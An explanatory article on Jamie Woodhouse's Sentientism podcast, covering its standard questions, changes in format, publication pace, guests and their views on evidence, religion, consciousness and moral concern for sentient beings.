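# The Sentientism podcast: format, guests and range of the Sentientist Conversations

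## The podcast, its host and its standard questions

*Sentientism* is an interview podcast and video series. Its host, Jamie Woodhouse, talks to scientists, writers, activists, philosophers and the occasional celebrity, and asks most of them the same questions: what is real, who matters, and how to make a better world. The podcast is named after the worldview he uses it to explore and promote. Woodhouse (2022) sums up that worldview as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings" in *I'm so happy to be doing the right thing*, an episode page that also carries the show's description and a running list of episodes. The series started in late 2020 and reached episode 247 in June 2026. Woodhouse calls the standard interview a Sentientist Conversation, which typically lasts about an hour and a half.

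Woodhouse spent a quarter of a century in the corporate world, then worked independently as a consultant, coach and volunteer, according to Spencer Greenberg, who had him as a guest on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. Greenberg divides Woodhouse's work on Sentientism into refining the philosophy, making more people aware of it, and building communities and movements around it. The Sentientism podcast does some of each. Guests test the ideas, sometimes by rejecting part of them, and almost every episode description ends with an invitation to join the community.

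Woodhouse therefore interviews guests from a position of his own, and he is open about it. In the description of a Sentientist Conversation, he sets out the questions and gives Sentientism's answer in the next sentence. He also argues back, as when the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo came on to discuss his book *The Moral Circle* and Woodhouse asked him whether it had to be a circle at all. But he does not claim to speak for all Sentientists, and in August 2024 he reminded listeners that he was "only one Sentientist" and that others would disagree.

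### What Woodhouse means by Sentientism

Woodhouse describes the worldview as naturalism and sentiocentrism combined. Naturalism here means forming beliefs about the world from evidence and reason, without appeal to the supernatural. Because this is a rule about how to form beliefs, Woodhouse speaks of a naturalistic epistemology, or theory of knowledge. Philosophers also use "naturalism" for the claim that nothing supernatural exists. The two usually go together, but somebody who follows the rule would have to give up the claim if good evidence for a god turned up.

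Sentiocentrism is the ethical view that all sentient beings, and only they, matter morally for their own sake. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, especially ones that feel good or bad. Such a being deserves moral consideration, which means that others should count its interests when they decide what to do, whether or not it is useful to anyone. On this view, a forest can matter a great deal, but only because of the sentient beings whose lives depend on it. Sentiocentrism differs from anthropocentrism, which puts humans at the centre, from biocentrism, which extends direct moral concern to all living things, and from ecocentrism, which extends it to whole ecosystems.

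The definition makes sentience the criterion for who counts but doesn't specify how much each being counts, so two people can both accept it and still disagree about whether a shrimp's pain matters as much as a human's. It also doesn't specify which beings are sentient. Woodhouse writes that they are "mostly human and non-human animals", which allows for other candidates, including the artificial minds that some guests bring up.

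Many philosophers use "sentientism" for sentiocentrism alone, which is broader than Woodhouse's use. A Christian who believes that every sentient creature deserves moral consideration because God made it is a sentientist in the philosophers' sense but not in Woodhouse's, because her reason rests on faith. An atheist who thinks that only humans count doesn't meet Woodhouse's definition either, because he excludes other sentient beings. Claudia Hirtenfelder's reading list for *Sentientism with Jamie Woodhouse*, a bonus episode of her podcast *The Animal Turn*, reflects both parts of that definition. It includes Alasdair Cochrane's *Sentientist Politics* and Kim Socha's *Animal Liberation and Atheism*.

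### Publication, pace and audience

The exact launch date is uncertain. The podcast directory Pod Engine, in its entry for Woodhouse (2020), lists the start of publishing as 11/12/2020, which could mean 12 November (American format) or 11 December (British format). The same entry puts the month first when it writes out a date, which is weak evidence for November.

Woodhouse releases the audio on Spotify, Apple Podcasts, Pocket Casts and other apps, and the video on YouTube. Fuller show notes go on the Sentientism website. Nearly all the episode descriptions link to the website, a Facebook group open to "everyone, Sentientist or not", and a form for joining an "I'm a Sentientist" wall. The operation looks small. On several older episodes Woodhouse thanks one person, Graham, for help, in one case with post-production. In August 2024 he thanked two supporters who had found what he called the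 show's secret Patreon, a page for regular donations.

New episodes have become less frequent. Woodhouse had reached number 55 by May 2021 and number 128 by 25 September 2022, and he published number 196 on 6 May 2024. Between the last two dates, a new number appeared about every nine days. In 2025 he published 22 new episodes, about one every 17 days, and reissued four old ones with remastered sound. From January to 7 June 2026 he published six episodes, about one every 26 days, and only four of them were new interviews. More than seven weeks passed between episode 244 on 4 March and episode 245 on 26 April. Episode 247 was still the newest on 24 June 2026. The episode descriptions contain no explanation for the slowdown.

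The number of listeners is harder to establish. In August 2024 Woodhouse reported 2,300 members in the Facebook group, from over 100 countries, and said the YouTube channel would soon have 14,000 subscribers. In March 2026 Woodhouse's *Sentientism* had 37 subscribers and 966 plays on Castbox, a podcast app, but those figures cover only that app. In late May 2026 the trade site Podnews showed the podcast with an average rating of 5.0 from 126 ratings across four apps. People who rate a podcast tend to like it, so the score is evidence of little beyond a loyal following. None of these figures gives total downloads or the number of listeners per episode.

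### Inside an episode

Episode 246, published on 3 May 2026, follows the usual order. The guest is Eva Meijer, a philosopher, novelist and visual artist. The recording opens with 48 seconds of clips from the conversation. Woodhouse then welcomes the audience. He often uses this slot to mention earlier episodes on related subjects. Meijer introduces herself at about three and a half minutes, and Woodhouse asks the first big question at 5:12.

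Woodhouse usually begins "What's real?" with the guest's biography, asking whether they grew up with a religion and what became of it, and then asks how they now decide what to believe. "What matters?" covers ethics and where the guest's sense of right and wrong comes from. "Who matters?" is about which beings deserve moral consideration. For "A better world?", the guest says what should change and how to bring it about. Most episodes finish with a minute or more on where to follow the guest's work.

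Woodhouse publishes the start time of each chapter. The table uses these times to show how long he spends on each question, in minutes and seconds, for each of five guests. The last column gives the full running time.

| Guest (episode) | What's real? | What matters? | Who matters? | A better world? | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva Meijer (246) | 28:05 | 13:53 | 25:01 | 21:08 | 1:33:19 |
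| Keith Frankish (234) | 56:32 | 10:15 | 32:16 | 10:46 | 2:01:52 |
| Ronen Bar (226) | 22:17 | 6:20 | 5:03 | 52:17 | 1:43:21 |
| Joan Slonczewski (238) | 17:14 | 47:57 for both | (see left) | 16:48 | 1:34:50 |
| Jack Waverley (235) | 26:30 | 4:06 for both | (see left) | 45:50 | 1:24:03 |

Woodhouse hardly varies the order of his questions, but the time spent on each differs widely between episodes. Meijer's conversation divides its time fairly evenly among them. Frankish, a philosopher of mind, spends nearly half of his two hours on what is real. Bar, who founded an organisation whose aim is for AI development to benefit all sentient beings, spends half of his episode on how to improve the world. Waverley, a marketing lecturer who studies how people consume animal products, covers what and who matters in four minutes. Slonczewski, a microbiologist and science fiction writer interested in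 microbial minds, spends 48 minutes on the same question. Woodhouse evidently lets guests spend longest on the questions they have most to say about.

This makes the interviews better but the answers harder to compare. Because the questions repeat, a listener can compare guests' answers across years of episodes. But the discussion of who matters lasted five minutes with Bar and 32 with Frankish, and a short answer may only mean that the conversation moved on. The chapter marks are also approximate. During the introduction, before Woodhouse had asked any of the standard questions, Slonczewski was already wondering what microbes might think or feel.

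### How the questions changed

The interview now has three official questions, but many episodes have four chapters. The mismatch comes from earlier wording, some of which Woodhouse has left in the descriptions of reissued episodes. Episode 55, with the writer and lecturer Christopher Sebastian, first came out in May 2021, and its description still refers to "the two most important questions", which were then "what's real?" and "what matters?". The same two questions appear in an early, undated post on the Sentientism website about the start-up founder Mikko Järvenpää.

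By episode 144, with the astrophysicist Katie Mack, the second question had become "who matters?". The reissue omits the original date, but the pace of releases between episode 128 (September 2022) and episode 196 (May 2024) suggests that it first appeared around February 2023.

Changing "What matters?" to "Who matters?" narrows the question to beings and excludes answers such as honesty, beauty or a healthy river. This brings it closer to the answer that Woodhouse himself favours and makes it slightly awkward for a guest who thinks that ecosystems matter in their own right. The change was more gradual than the descriptions suggest. Woodhouse had already headed a chapter "What (& who) Matters?" in episode 28, one of the early conversations, and Meijer's 2026 episode still has a separate chapter for each question.

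"How can we make a better world?" became a standard question gradually, after guests had already been talking about the future for some time. Woodhouse (2024), in *Sentientism*, still spoke of two questions when he introduced episode 196 on 6 May 2024, although that conversation already had a section called "A Better Future?". His summaries of episodes 178 and 179 on the Sentientism website include all three questions, as does the general description of *Sentientism* on Apple Podcasts as it stood on 27 April 2024. The standard text for individual episodes included all three by late August, when he released episode 211.

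He did not expand his slogan to cover how to make the world better. "Evidence" and "reason" answer what is real, or at least how to find out, and "compassion for all sentient beings" answers who matters. The slogan gives a direction but leaves the choice of methods to the guests, which may partly explain why this chapter lasts 11 minutes with one guest and 52 with another.

### Episodes outside the standard format

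Of the 38 episodes numbered 210 to 247, 29 are built on the standard questions. Another five are interviews about a new book, each with at least one returning guest. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, for example, discuss *What Are Zoos For?* in episode 223. Woodhouse explains in the description that they had already covered the usual questions in episodes 48, 54 and 158, and he replaces them with chapters on how people justify zoos, what a good zoo would look like, and how zoos compare with sanctuaries and the wild.

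Three of the remaining four are cross-posts, episodes of other podcasts that Woodhouse republishes because he was the guest. Episode 245 comes from Carrie Freeman's podcast and radio show *In Tune to Nature*, and episode 247 from Michael Waite's *Brain Shaman*. Episode 210 comes from *The RE Podcast*, whose host, Louisa Jane Smith, teaches religious education in England and had been Woodhouse's guest five episodes earlier. Because Woodhouse answers the questions in cross-posts, they are more useful for hearing him explain Sentientism at length than for learning what other people think of it. They are numbered like ordinary episodes, so the figure of 247 overstates how many Sentientist Conversations there have been.

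The remastered episodes do not add to that figure, since each keeps its original number. Woodhouse reissued five of them, numbers 28, 51, 55, 56 and 144, between October 2024 and March 2025. Episode 56, a conversation with the science fiction author Peter Watts, reappeared in the feed on 21 March 2025, two days before the new episode 224. It still has the old two-question introduction, although it appears among interviews recorded years later when the series is sorted by date.

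Episode 230, released in July 2025, has no guest. It is a 44-minute talk that Woodhouse gave to religious education teachers from Northumberland, in the north of England. He introduces non-religious worldviews, explains where Sentientism came from and how it relates to other "isms", and offers four ideas for lessons. One asks pupils to imagine a Sentientist world. Another, titled "What's True? Who Matters? Now What?", adapts the podcast's questions for the classroom. Woodhouse lists similar sessions for a Church of England diocese, a Welsh association of religious education advisers, and several of the local committees that set the religious education curriculum in England.

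## Who has been interviewed

A recent sample of 25 episodes, numbered 223 to 247, contains 22 interviews, two cross-posts and one talk to teachers. Woodhouse published them between March 2025 and June 2026. Three of the interviews have two guests each, so 25 people were interviewed.

The table counts each interview once and sorts it by the guest's main occupation, as Woodhouse describes it. If he mentions a university post, the table uses the guest's field of research. Otherwise it uses the first occupation he gives.

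| Group | Interviews | Guests (episode) |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 6 | Heather Browning and Walter Veit (223), Mark Rowlands (227), Jeff Sebo (229), Keith Frankish (234), John Sanbonmatsu (244), Eva Meijer (246) |
| Founders and campaigners | 5 | Anders Reagan (225), Ronen Bar (226), Seb Alex (231), Steven Rouk (233), Tom Cledwyn (236) |
| Writers and artists | 4 | Elizabeth MeLampy (232), Isabella La Rocca Gonzalez (240), Ray Nayler (242), Mari Andrew (243) |
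| Natural and environmental scientists | 3 | Mike Berners-Lee (224), Jonathan Balcombe (228), Joan Slonczewski (238) |
| Academics in other fields | 3 | Jack Waverley, marketing (235); David Clough, theology (239); John Adenitire and Raffael Fasel, law (241) |
| Educators | 1 | Heather Marshall and Michelle St John (237) |

Philosophers are the largest group by a narrow margin, partly because of the rule for classifying guests. MeLampy is a lawyer who has litigated for an environmental non-profit, but Woodhouse calls her an author first. Slonczewski has twice won a major award for science fiction novels, and Meijer writes fiction and poetry as well as philosophy. Moving MeLampy to law and the other two to the writers would leave philosophers, campaigners and writers with five interviews each. A firmer finding is that a guest holds a university post of some kind in at least ten of the 22 interviews.

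The sample is recent and may not represent the earlier years. For example, it contains no psychologists, but the interview list on the Sentientism website includes several between episodes 168 and 200: Tania Lombrozo of Princeton (168), Luke McGuire of Exeter (170), the author Melanie Joy (179), and three researchers from the University of Stirling in a single episode (200).

### Guests from the whole run

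The best-known philosopher on the show is probably Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation Now* and appeared in episodes 156 and 218. Animals are central to his work, as they are to Sanbonmatsu's, while Frankish mostly writes about consciousness. Nicolas Delon (159) discussed whether agents that are not sentient should matter too, a question that bears directly on Woodhouse's definition of who counts.

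Many of the scientists study minds or behaviour. Woodhouse introduces Mark Solms (112), a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, as the discoverer of the brain mechanisms of dreaming. Balcombe studies animal behaviour and wrote *What a Fish Knows*. *Jamie Woodhouse*, a guest profile on the website of the humanist podcast Humanism Now, includes Woodhouse's conversation with the primatologist Frans de Waal about animal morality. Other scientists' work relates more to the question "what's real?" than to animals. Katie Mack (144) researches dark matter and the end of the universe, and Justine Karst (220) studies the fungi that live on the roots of forest trees.

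Among the animal advocates, Kim Stallwood (33) has one of the longest careers. He took a job in a chicken slaughterhouse in 1973, became a vegetarian the following year, and was later the second employee of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming. The British Library now holds his archive. Alene Anello (128), the founder and president of Legal Impact for Chickens, combines advocacy with legal work.

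Woodhouse has a YouTube playlist for his interviews with lawyers. Michael Dorf (145) teaches constitutional law at Cornell and clerked for a US Supreme Court justice. Delci Winders (163) is an animal protection lawyer. Adenitire and Fasel wrote a book arguing for constitutions based on sentience. Adenitire is also a trustee of Humanists UK.

The educators include Zoe Weil (201), co-founder of the Institute for Humane Education, and Laura Chepner (194), the Vegan Society's education officer. St John worked as a prosecutor and a magistrate before founding VinE (Veganism in Education). Marshall, who appeared with her, trains religious education teachers at Edge Hill University.

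La Rocca Gonzalez, an artist and photographer, spent 11 years on *Censored Landscapes*, her book about places where people farm and slaughter animals. The project began with an egg farm whose owners had abandoned 50,000 caged hens. She told Woodhouse that she wasn't brave enough to go into working farms undercover, so she photographed the land around them. Jo-Anne McArthur (162), a photojournalist, documents the lives of individual animals.

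All three science fiction authors have also worked in another profession. Peter Watts (56) was a marine-mammal biologist, Nayler was a US Foreign Service officer, and Slonczewski still works as a microbiologist. The protagonist of Slonczewski's latest novel has a mind full of sentient microbes and has to negotiate with her intelligent house.

In his show description, Woodhouse also promises celebrities. The clearest example is Alexandra Paul (165), an actress, activist and health coach. Natalie Bennett (222), a member of the House of Lords and former leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, is well known in British politics.

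### Where the guests come from

About 18 of the 22 interviews in the sample are with British or North American guests. The count is based on where guests work or grew up, and is approximate because Woodhouse doesn't always give a country. The other four guests are Bar from Israel, Alex from Lebanon, Meijer from the Netherlands, and Frankish, who is British but lives in Crete. No guest in the sample works mainly in Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia.

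The podcast's guests include people who work in plant-based food and animal advocacy in Africa, the Middle East and Pakistan. Hakeem Jimo (episode 196) runs Veggie Victory, Nigeria's first plant-based food technology company. Amy Wilson (episode 41) grew up in South Africa after apartheid and founded two animal law organisations, one of which covers all of Africa. Alex (episode 231), who is of Armenian descent, founded the Middle East Vegan Society after noticing how little animal advocacy the region had. He also worked with a Lebanese group to open a support centre in Beirut for vegans and animal rights activists. Altamush Saeed teaches what Woodhouse describes as the first animal law advocacy course in Pakistan.

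These four guests all work in animal advocacy, law or plant-based food. The show seems to reach beyond Europe and North America mainly through the animal movement and less often through philosophy or science, though Solms in Cape Town is an exception. Varda Mehrotra (161), who co-founded the Indian animal organisation Samayu, raised a related problem within the movement, asking why campaigners in India borrow narratives from the global north when their own country has a rich history of concern for animals.

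### Return visits

At least six guests have come back for another interview:

| Guest | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Walter Veit | 48, 158, 223 |
| Heather Browning | 54, 223 |
| Jeff Sebo | 26, 229 |
| Peter Singer | 156, 218 |
| John Sanbonmatsu | 171, 244 |
| John Adenitire | 7, 241 |

Four of the 22 interviews in the sample feature a returning guest. Weil has done two episodes. Adenitire had the longest gap between interviews, from almost the beginning of the series until December 2025. His second interview, with Fasel, is about how constitutions could protect sentient beings and which rights those beings should have.

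Returning guests give the show continuity but take up places that could go to new guests. On his second visit, for instance, Sanbonmatsu attacks the idea of ethical animal farming in detail. The writers he criticises, including Michael Pollan and Temple Grandin, do not take part.

### How guests reach the show, and who is missing

Woodhouse's episode notes include no rules for choosing guests, and the occupations listed in his show description cover nearly everyone with something to say in public.

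The notes give some clues about how Woodhouse hears of people. Weil introduced him to Cledwyn, whose project gives people $500 each to do something generous for somebody else. Woodhouse also mentions a conference talk by Waverley and an appearance by Karst on another podcast, though he doesn't say whether either led to an invitation.

Half of the interviews in the sample feature the guest's latest book or a recent one. These guests often have links to earlier guests, which Woodhouse points out when he welcomes them. Singer and the anthropologist Barbara King, both earlier guests, endorsed Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, and five others endorsed *Censored Landscapes*. These links suggest that one guest leads to another, although people who write about animals would probably know each other's work anyway.

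In 16 of the 22 interviews, the guest's research, writing or campaigning is substantially about animals and takes their interests seriously. This broad category includes Rowlands, who has written books on animal rights, Andrew, whose episode covers her move into animal advocacy, and full-time campaigners such as Rouk.

The remaining six are Berners-Lee, Reagan, Frankish, Cledwyn, Slonczewski and Nayler. In Woodhouse's notes, three of them express concern for beings other than humans. Berners-Lee wants a better world "for humans and other beings", Cledwyn's project pays for kindness to humans or animals, and Nayler thinks ethics means treating other beings as just as important as oneself. That brings the total expressing such concern to 19 of 22. The other three shouldn't be counted as opponents, because their work is about other subjects (peace, consciousness and microbes).

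None of the guests in the sample farms animals or produces meat for a living, and Woodhouse presents none of them as a defender of human priority, the view that human interests should come first. Browning, a former zookeeper and zoo animal welfare officer, comes closest to speaking for an industry that keeps animals. She and Veit defend good zoos, but not every existing zoo, and they say they judge zoos from the animals' point of view.

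Episodes 159 to 201 have the same gap. The farmer in episode 192, Jimmy Videle, grows vegetables without animal products. Molly Elwood (175) is the chief executive of a fictional meat company, Elwoods Organic Dog Meat. Woodhouse devoted episode 186 to the argument that farming can be good for animals because it gives them lives they would not otherwise have, but he discussed it with Nick Pendergrast, a host of the animal advocacy show *Freedom of Species*.

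Some guests have worked in animal agriculture. Jim Mason (219) milked cows and killed chickens on his family's farm as a boy, and Stallwood worked in a slaughterhouse. Both later became campaigners against the industry, so they can describe the work but don't defend it as a working farmer would.

Woodhouse invites many people who have built careers on the idea that animals matter. If most guests agree with that idea, it is partly because of how he chooses them, so their agreement is weak evidence of how common the view is among scientists, philosophers or the public. The disagreements are more informative, because they arise between people who share that starting point. Listeners who want the strongest case for putting humans first will have to look elsewhere, or rely on Woodhouse and his guests to present it fairly.

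### What an appearance implies

Guests on the show are not necessarily Sentientists, and a listener can only tell from what they say. Clough is a Methodist preacher, and Woodhouse titled his episode "Religious people and atheists should team up to help animals", which implies that the two groups remain distinct. Waverley, by contrast, volunteered during his introduction that he adopts "a sentiocentric or Sentientist perspective".

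Some guests have their own pages on the Sentientism website. The address of Meijer's includes the phrase "sentientist-pledge", but without a statement from her, this is not good evidence that she endorses the worldview. The phrase may just be a label for a section of the site, and Woodhouse links to the page under "Follow Eva", next to her personal website, without mentioning a pledge.

The "I'm a Sentientist" wall is better evidence, because its title is a first-person declaration. In the notes for episode 39, Woodhouse invites listeners to "Join Lynda on our 'wall'", which implies that his guest, the sociologist Lynda Korimboccus, was already on it. In most other episodes he writes only "Join our" wall, which doesn't show whether the guest has joined. Even people on the wall may not be attached to the name. Korimboccus said "I don't like labels" when the conversation turned to religion.

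Woodhouse sometimes calls people sentientists himself, though not always seriously. When introducing Dorf, he mentions that the law professor has appeared on *The Daily Show* with Jon Stewart, whom he calls "another suspected sentientist".

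## How guests answer "What's real?"

Most guests answer "What's real?" by first describing their religious or non-religious upbringing, then explaining how they form beliefs now. Woodhouse's own story is similar. Emma Park (2023), who interviewed him for the *Freethinker*, writes that he grew up in a broadly Anglican tradition and became an atheist in his teens. He then turned to humanism, but worried that it centred too much on one species.

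### Why belief comes before ethics

In Clearer Thinking's *Evidence, reason, and compassion for all sentient beings* (2022), Woodhouse gave Greenberg what amounts to a reason for asking about belief first. He said that the world's suffering comes from false beliefs and not really from a failure of compassion. His example was any belief that ranks a god, a church, an autocratic leader or a party state above ordinary sentient beings. Somebody who thinks God wants gay people pushed off a roof can do it and believe it is good.

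Woodhouse has also made the claim more cautiously, telling Park that the world's problems seem to come from either a failure of compassion or a failure of evidence and reasoning. In *All of JamieWoodhouse's Comments + Replies*, a page of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, he writes that he doesn't think compassion alone is enough. The cautious version is easier to defend because a person can know that a pig is suffering and not care, and correcting her beliefs wouldn't help.

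Woodhouse counts many things as evidence. He told Greenberg that even a religious experience qualifies, though he thinks brain chemistry explains it better than a god does. Greenberg asked about people who hear God's voice while praying, and suggested that Woodhouse was simply starting from a low estimate of the chance that God exists. Woodhouse replied "Maybe", but said his estimate was low because he had seen no credible evidence, and that it wasn't zero. He and a religious guest can therefore agree that an experience is evidence but disagree about how strong it is.

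### Evidence, faith and doubt

Michael Dorf (145) reasons in much the same way. He grew up in New York, Jewish "but mostly culturally", and his father was not at all religious but was the most ethical person he knew. In Sentientism's *A US Constitution For All Sentient Beings*, he says he has never been able to choose what to believe. If a god appeared, he would adjust his views in response to the evidence, and "that itself would be a kind of naturalism". For now, his main evidence against a benevolent god is the existence of evil. His wife's parents survived the Holocaust, and the Nazis killed all her other relatives. He says he might be open to the idea of a malevolent creator.

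David Clough (239) also brings up the Holocaust, but draws a different conclusion. In Sentientism's *Religious people and atheists should team up to help animals*, he calls faith and intellectual inquiry "one and the same project". He argues that if the universe depends on God, understanding it better can never reveal anything foreign to faith. When Woodhouse asked whether anything could change his faith, he said yes and gave a deep inconsistency as an example. He had once tried to take the death of God seriously and found it psychologically unsustainable, but he said this was an insight into his own formation, not into the truth.

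Clough accepts that the Holocaust doesn't fit the world theologians had described. He says some people respond by giving up theology and others by reshaping it. A naturalist may worry that a faith believers can always reshape is never really tested. Clough could answer that scientists also revise a theory before they abandon it, but he doesn't say how bad an inconsistency would have to be before he stopped revising. Dorf, by contrast, treats the Holocaust as a reason not to believe.

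Lisa Kemmerer (121) worries more about reason than about faith. She taught philosophy and religion at Montana State University Billings before founding Tapestry, a vegan educational organisation. In Sentientism's *Compassion is a boundless capacity*, she says that she has "very little faith in human reasoning" and cites Descartes, who reasoned that animals aren't sentient. She would still use reason, but with humility, because humans have so much power that their arrogance is dangerous. Her position is closer to Woodhouse's than it sounds. He told Greenberg that humility is the central power of science because it allows people to correct their mistakes. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (155) said in another Sentientism interview that if human brains evolved naturally, there is no reason to assume that they can understand the universe.

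Amy Wilson (41) left organised religion but not spirituality. In Sentientism's *Morality isn't linked to religion* (2021), she describes being a Presbyterian at a convent school, where she felt excluded and "lesser". She later wondered whether being bisexual meant she was damned to hell. She left because of religion's inconsistencies and what she saw as its warped ethics, but she remains open to the idea that everyone is part of a universal consciousness. Woodhouse's rule for forming beliefs allows her to treat this as a possibility, but she would need evidence to believe it. A feeling of connection would be weak evidence because other people can't check it, just as they can't check a voice heard in prayer.

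Mark Rowlands (227) grew up in a nonreligious family, and his profile on the Sentientism website lists his worldview as naturalistic. But in Sentientism's *Should we be more dog?* (2025), he says he has come to think "real" is ambiguous. Seen from the outside, he is an unremarkable being leading an unremarkable life, but from the inside his life is a hub of meaning and what he wants matters deeply. He cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in "The Absurd" that the two views can't both be true and that people can't give up either.

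Woodhouse asked Rowlands whether the subjective might just be another part of objective reality. That would explain how both views can exist, since it is a fact about the world that Rowlands's life matters to him. But it wouldn't settle whether his life matters as much as it seems to from the inside, which is where the two views differ.

### Frankish on the illusion of consciousness

Keith Frankish (234) is best known for illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness is an introspective illusion. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of experience, such as the way red looks or a toothache hurts. Many philosophers call these qualities qualia and think of them as private, impossible to describe fully, and known directly by the person who has them. They then face the "hard problem" of explaining how a physical brain could produce such things. Frankish thinks they have misunderstood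 what needs explaining.

In Sentientism's *Is Your Suffering An Illusion?*, Frankish starts from a distinction he takes from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Daniel Dennett. The "manifest image" is the world as it appears to people, with its solid objects, colours and values. The "scientific image" is the world as science describes it. Frankish wants to reconcile the two without discarding either. Colours, for example, seem to be simple properties of surfaces. Scientists don't find such properties there, and the brain has no more colour in it than the rest of the world does, though people often conclude that colours must be in the mind. Either science is missing a dimension of reality, or colours are in the world but are not what people take them to be. Frankish prefers the second explanation.

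He explains the mind in the same way. The brain monitors its own activity and builds a simplified picture of it. Somebody in severe pain can't concentrate, feels sick, struggles to move or talk, and desperately wants the pain to stop. In introspection, all this seems to be one simple feel, known immediately. Frankish thinks the pain is real but its simplicity and immediacy are an illusion. He distinguishes an illusion, in which something isn't the way it seems, from a hallucination, in which nothing is there. In *Illusionism and Its Implications for Conscious AI*, an episode of PRISM's podcast about machine consciousness, he compares qualia to the "vital force" that people once thought living things needed, which biologists rejected without denying that life exists.

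Woodhouse raised an objection on behalf of panpsychists, who think that consciousness exists throughout nature. He said that what people experience may be illusory, but experience itself can't be, because having an illusion is an experience. Frankish replied that "seeming" is a cluster of judgements, beliefs and other reactions. A person is under the illusion of having qualia if she believes and reacts as she would if she were directly acquainted with them.

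This makes illusionism consistent, but it will only persuade people who accept that a full account of those judgements and reactions would leave nothing out. Someone who thinks it would leave out the hurting will say that Frankish has changed the subject. Frankish also argues that a living organism could only know its own qualia through some kind of detector, and that detectors make mistakes. He expects introspection to be at least as fallible as perception.

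Woodhouse suggested that people who treat their inner experience as beyond doubt give it too much weight, much as religious people do with a revelation. The comparison is slightly awkward for him, since he had told Greenberg that his own experience of sentience was "quite fundamental" to his thinking. If Frankish is right, Woodhouse can still be confident that he is sentient, but he can't claim to know directly what his sentience is.

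Frankish stressed in his introduction that he doesn't think sentience is an illusion. This matters for Sentientism because if being sentient meant having qualia, and nobody had them, a worldview that gives moral consideration to sentient beings would apply to no one. Frankish avoids this result because he thinks creatures really do have experiences, which they seek out or struggle to escape. He also thinks scientists can find out whether an animal is suffering by studying its sensitivities, its reactions and whether it is flourishing. "It's all there if we just go and look," he told Woodhouse.

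This helps anyone who wants to base ethics on evidence. A philosopher who believes in qualia would object that a creature might show all the reactions and feel nothing, so researchers would identify the wrong beings as sentient. Woodhouse doesn't take a side. In the FAQ on the Sentientism website, he writes that the perspectives of sentient beings matter to them whatever consciousness turns out to be, and he lists illusionism among the possibilities.

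Frankish doesn't think facts about suffering can prove that anyone ought to care about it. He said that no deductive argument leads from unquestionable premises to concern for a particular creature, and that at some point a person makes a commitment. Woodhouse agreed that "it might just be a choice".

### Does compassion need naturalism?

If compassion is a choice, it is less obvious why it should need naturalism. Yet Woodhouse told Greenberg that the two are "intimately connected". The reasons he gave in that interview amount to an argument with four premises:

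1. Any being that can suffer deserves moral consideration, because there is no rational reason to exclude it.
2. To give that consideration, people need to know which beings are sentient and what they experience.
3. Evidence and reasoning are the way to find out, because a belief without good evidence is arbitrary.
4. False beliefs can lead people to put something above sentient beings, and so to harm them.

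He concludes that compassion for all sentient beings belongs with a naturalistic way of forming beliefs.

Naturalism doesn't supply the first premise. When Park asked where universal compassion comes from, Woodhouse again said that it "can just be a choice". He added that people who already care about humans, pets and some wild animals should extend their compassion to every sentient being if they want to be consistent. That is a good argument against someone who already cares about suffering in general, but a weaker one against someone who cares about her dog because it is hers.

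The second and third premises are strong, but they only show that people need evidence about sentience. Someone could accept the best research on pain in fish and still pray every morning. In the Sentientism FAQ, Woodhouse says he has recast Sentientism to apply evidence and reason "in all domains", not just when deciding who is sentient. The fourth premise therefore has to justify this broader requirement.

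Hauskeller gives an example that supports it. He told Woodhouse that some people denied that animals feel pain because, if they did, the way humans treat them would be too horrible for God to allow. But Woodhouse's own list of things that people put above sentient beings includes leaders and party states, which aren't supernatural. A nationalist may have all his facts right and care more about his country than about the people it harms, so better evidence wouldn't necessarily change his priorities.

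Clough's religious case for animals is a more direct challenge. He argues that one God created all creatures, declared them good and wills their flourishing. In Genesis 1, humans and other animals eat plants, and Isaiah looks forward to a time when they will live in peace. Jesus says God cares about the fall of a single sparrow. Clough concludes that Christians should never make fellow creatures suffer unnecessarily, and that using animals for food is now unnecessary in almost every context. He has been vegan for at least 20 years.

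Clough's example shows that a person can have compassion for all sentient beings without sharing Woodhouse's naturalism. It doesn't show that Christianity reliably leads people to that compassion. Genesis also gives humans dominion over animals and, after the flood, permission to eat them, and many Christians give those passages more weight. Clough answers that people who want to exploit animals will use whatever ideology is available, religious or secular. Woodhouse conceded part of this, saying that communities dominated by atheists and humanists had not arrived at the animal ethics he and Clough share.

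Kemmerer goes further and claims that religious people are easier to persuade. She said she had never had a serious conversation with a serious Christian who ended it by defending what humans do to animals, but atheists were a "whole different picture". In her view, religions already teach compassion, so she can appeal to her listeners' existing beliefs. Her report is useful as an experienced campaigner's advice, but weak as a comparison between the two groups. She chose the conversations, she is unusually good at arguing from religious texts, and people who agree with her may not change what they eat. Even if she is right that religious belief makes people easier to persuade, the belief could still be false.

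In his best reply, Woodhouse told Greenberg that he respects religious reformers, but that fundamentalists have the stronger argument within a faith because they have "the books at their back". If good means whatever God commands, compassion is good only as long as God commands it, and a reformer can't object to a cruel command by pointing to the suffering it causes.

This is a serious problem for an ethics based on divine commands, but Clough told Woodhouse that he doesn't rely on commands. He thinks of ethics as a response to God's love. Someone who finds a wounded rabbit by the road, he said, doesn't need an instruction from God, because the need to help is already clear. An atheist could respond to the rabbit in the same way, so the example doesn't favour either worldview.

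Woodhouse has softened his wording. What appears to be an older version of the Sentientism FAQ contrasts naturalism with a "supernatural or religious worldview". The other version replaces "worldview" with "epistemology" and adds that some people with religious beliefs form them naturalistically. A Christian who came to believe in God by weighing the evidence would therefore meet Woodhouse's standard for forming beliefs, even if he thought she had weighed it badly. It is less clear whether Clough meets it, because he began with his faith but is willing to question it.

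## How guests answer "Who matters?" and "How can we make a better world?"

"What matters?" is about which things are good or bad, and "who matters?" is about whose good counts. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. For example, two people may both think pain is bad but disagree about whether a crab's pain counts, or both think crabs count but disagree about whether a crab loses anything by living in a comfortable tank.

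Woodhouse's answer to "who matters?" is every sentient being, and his answer to "what matters?" follows from this. He told the philosopher Eva Meijer in Sentientism's *Citizens' Assemblies, But With Animals & Plants* (episode 245 on that page, but 246 in the podcast feed) that what matters to a being is its own perspective, including its desires, experiences and flourishing. He cares about justice and love because of the difference they make to those experiences.

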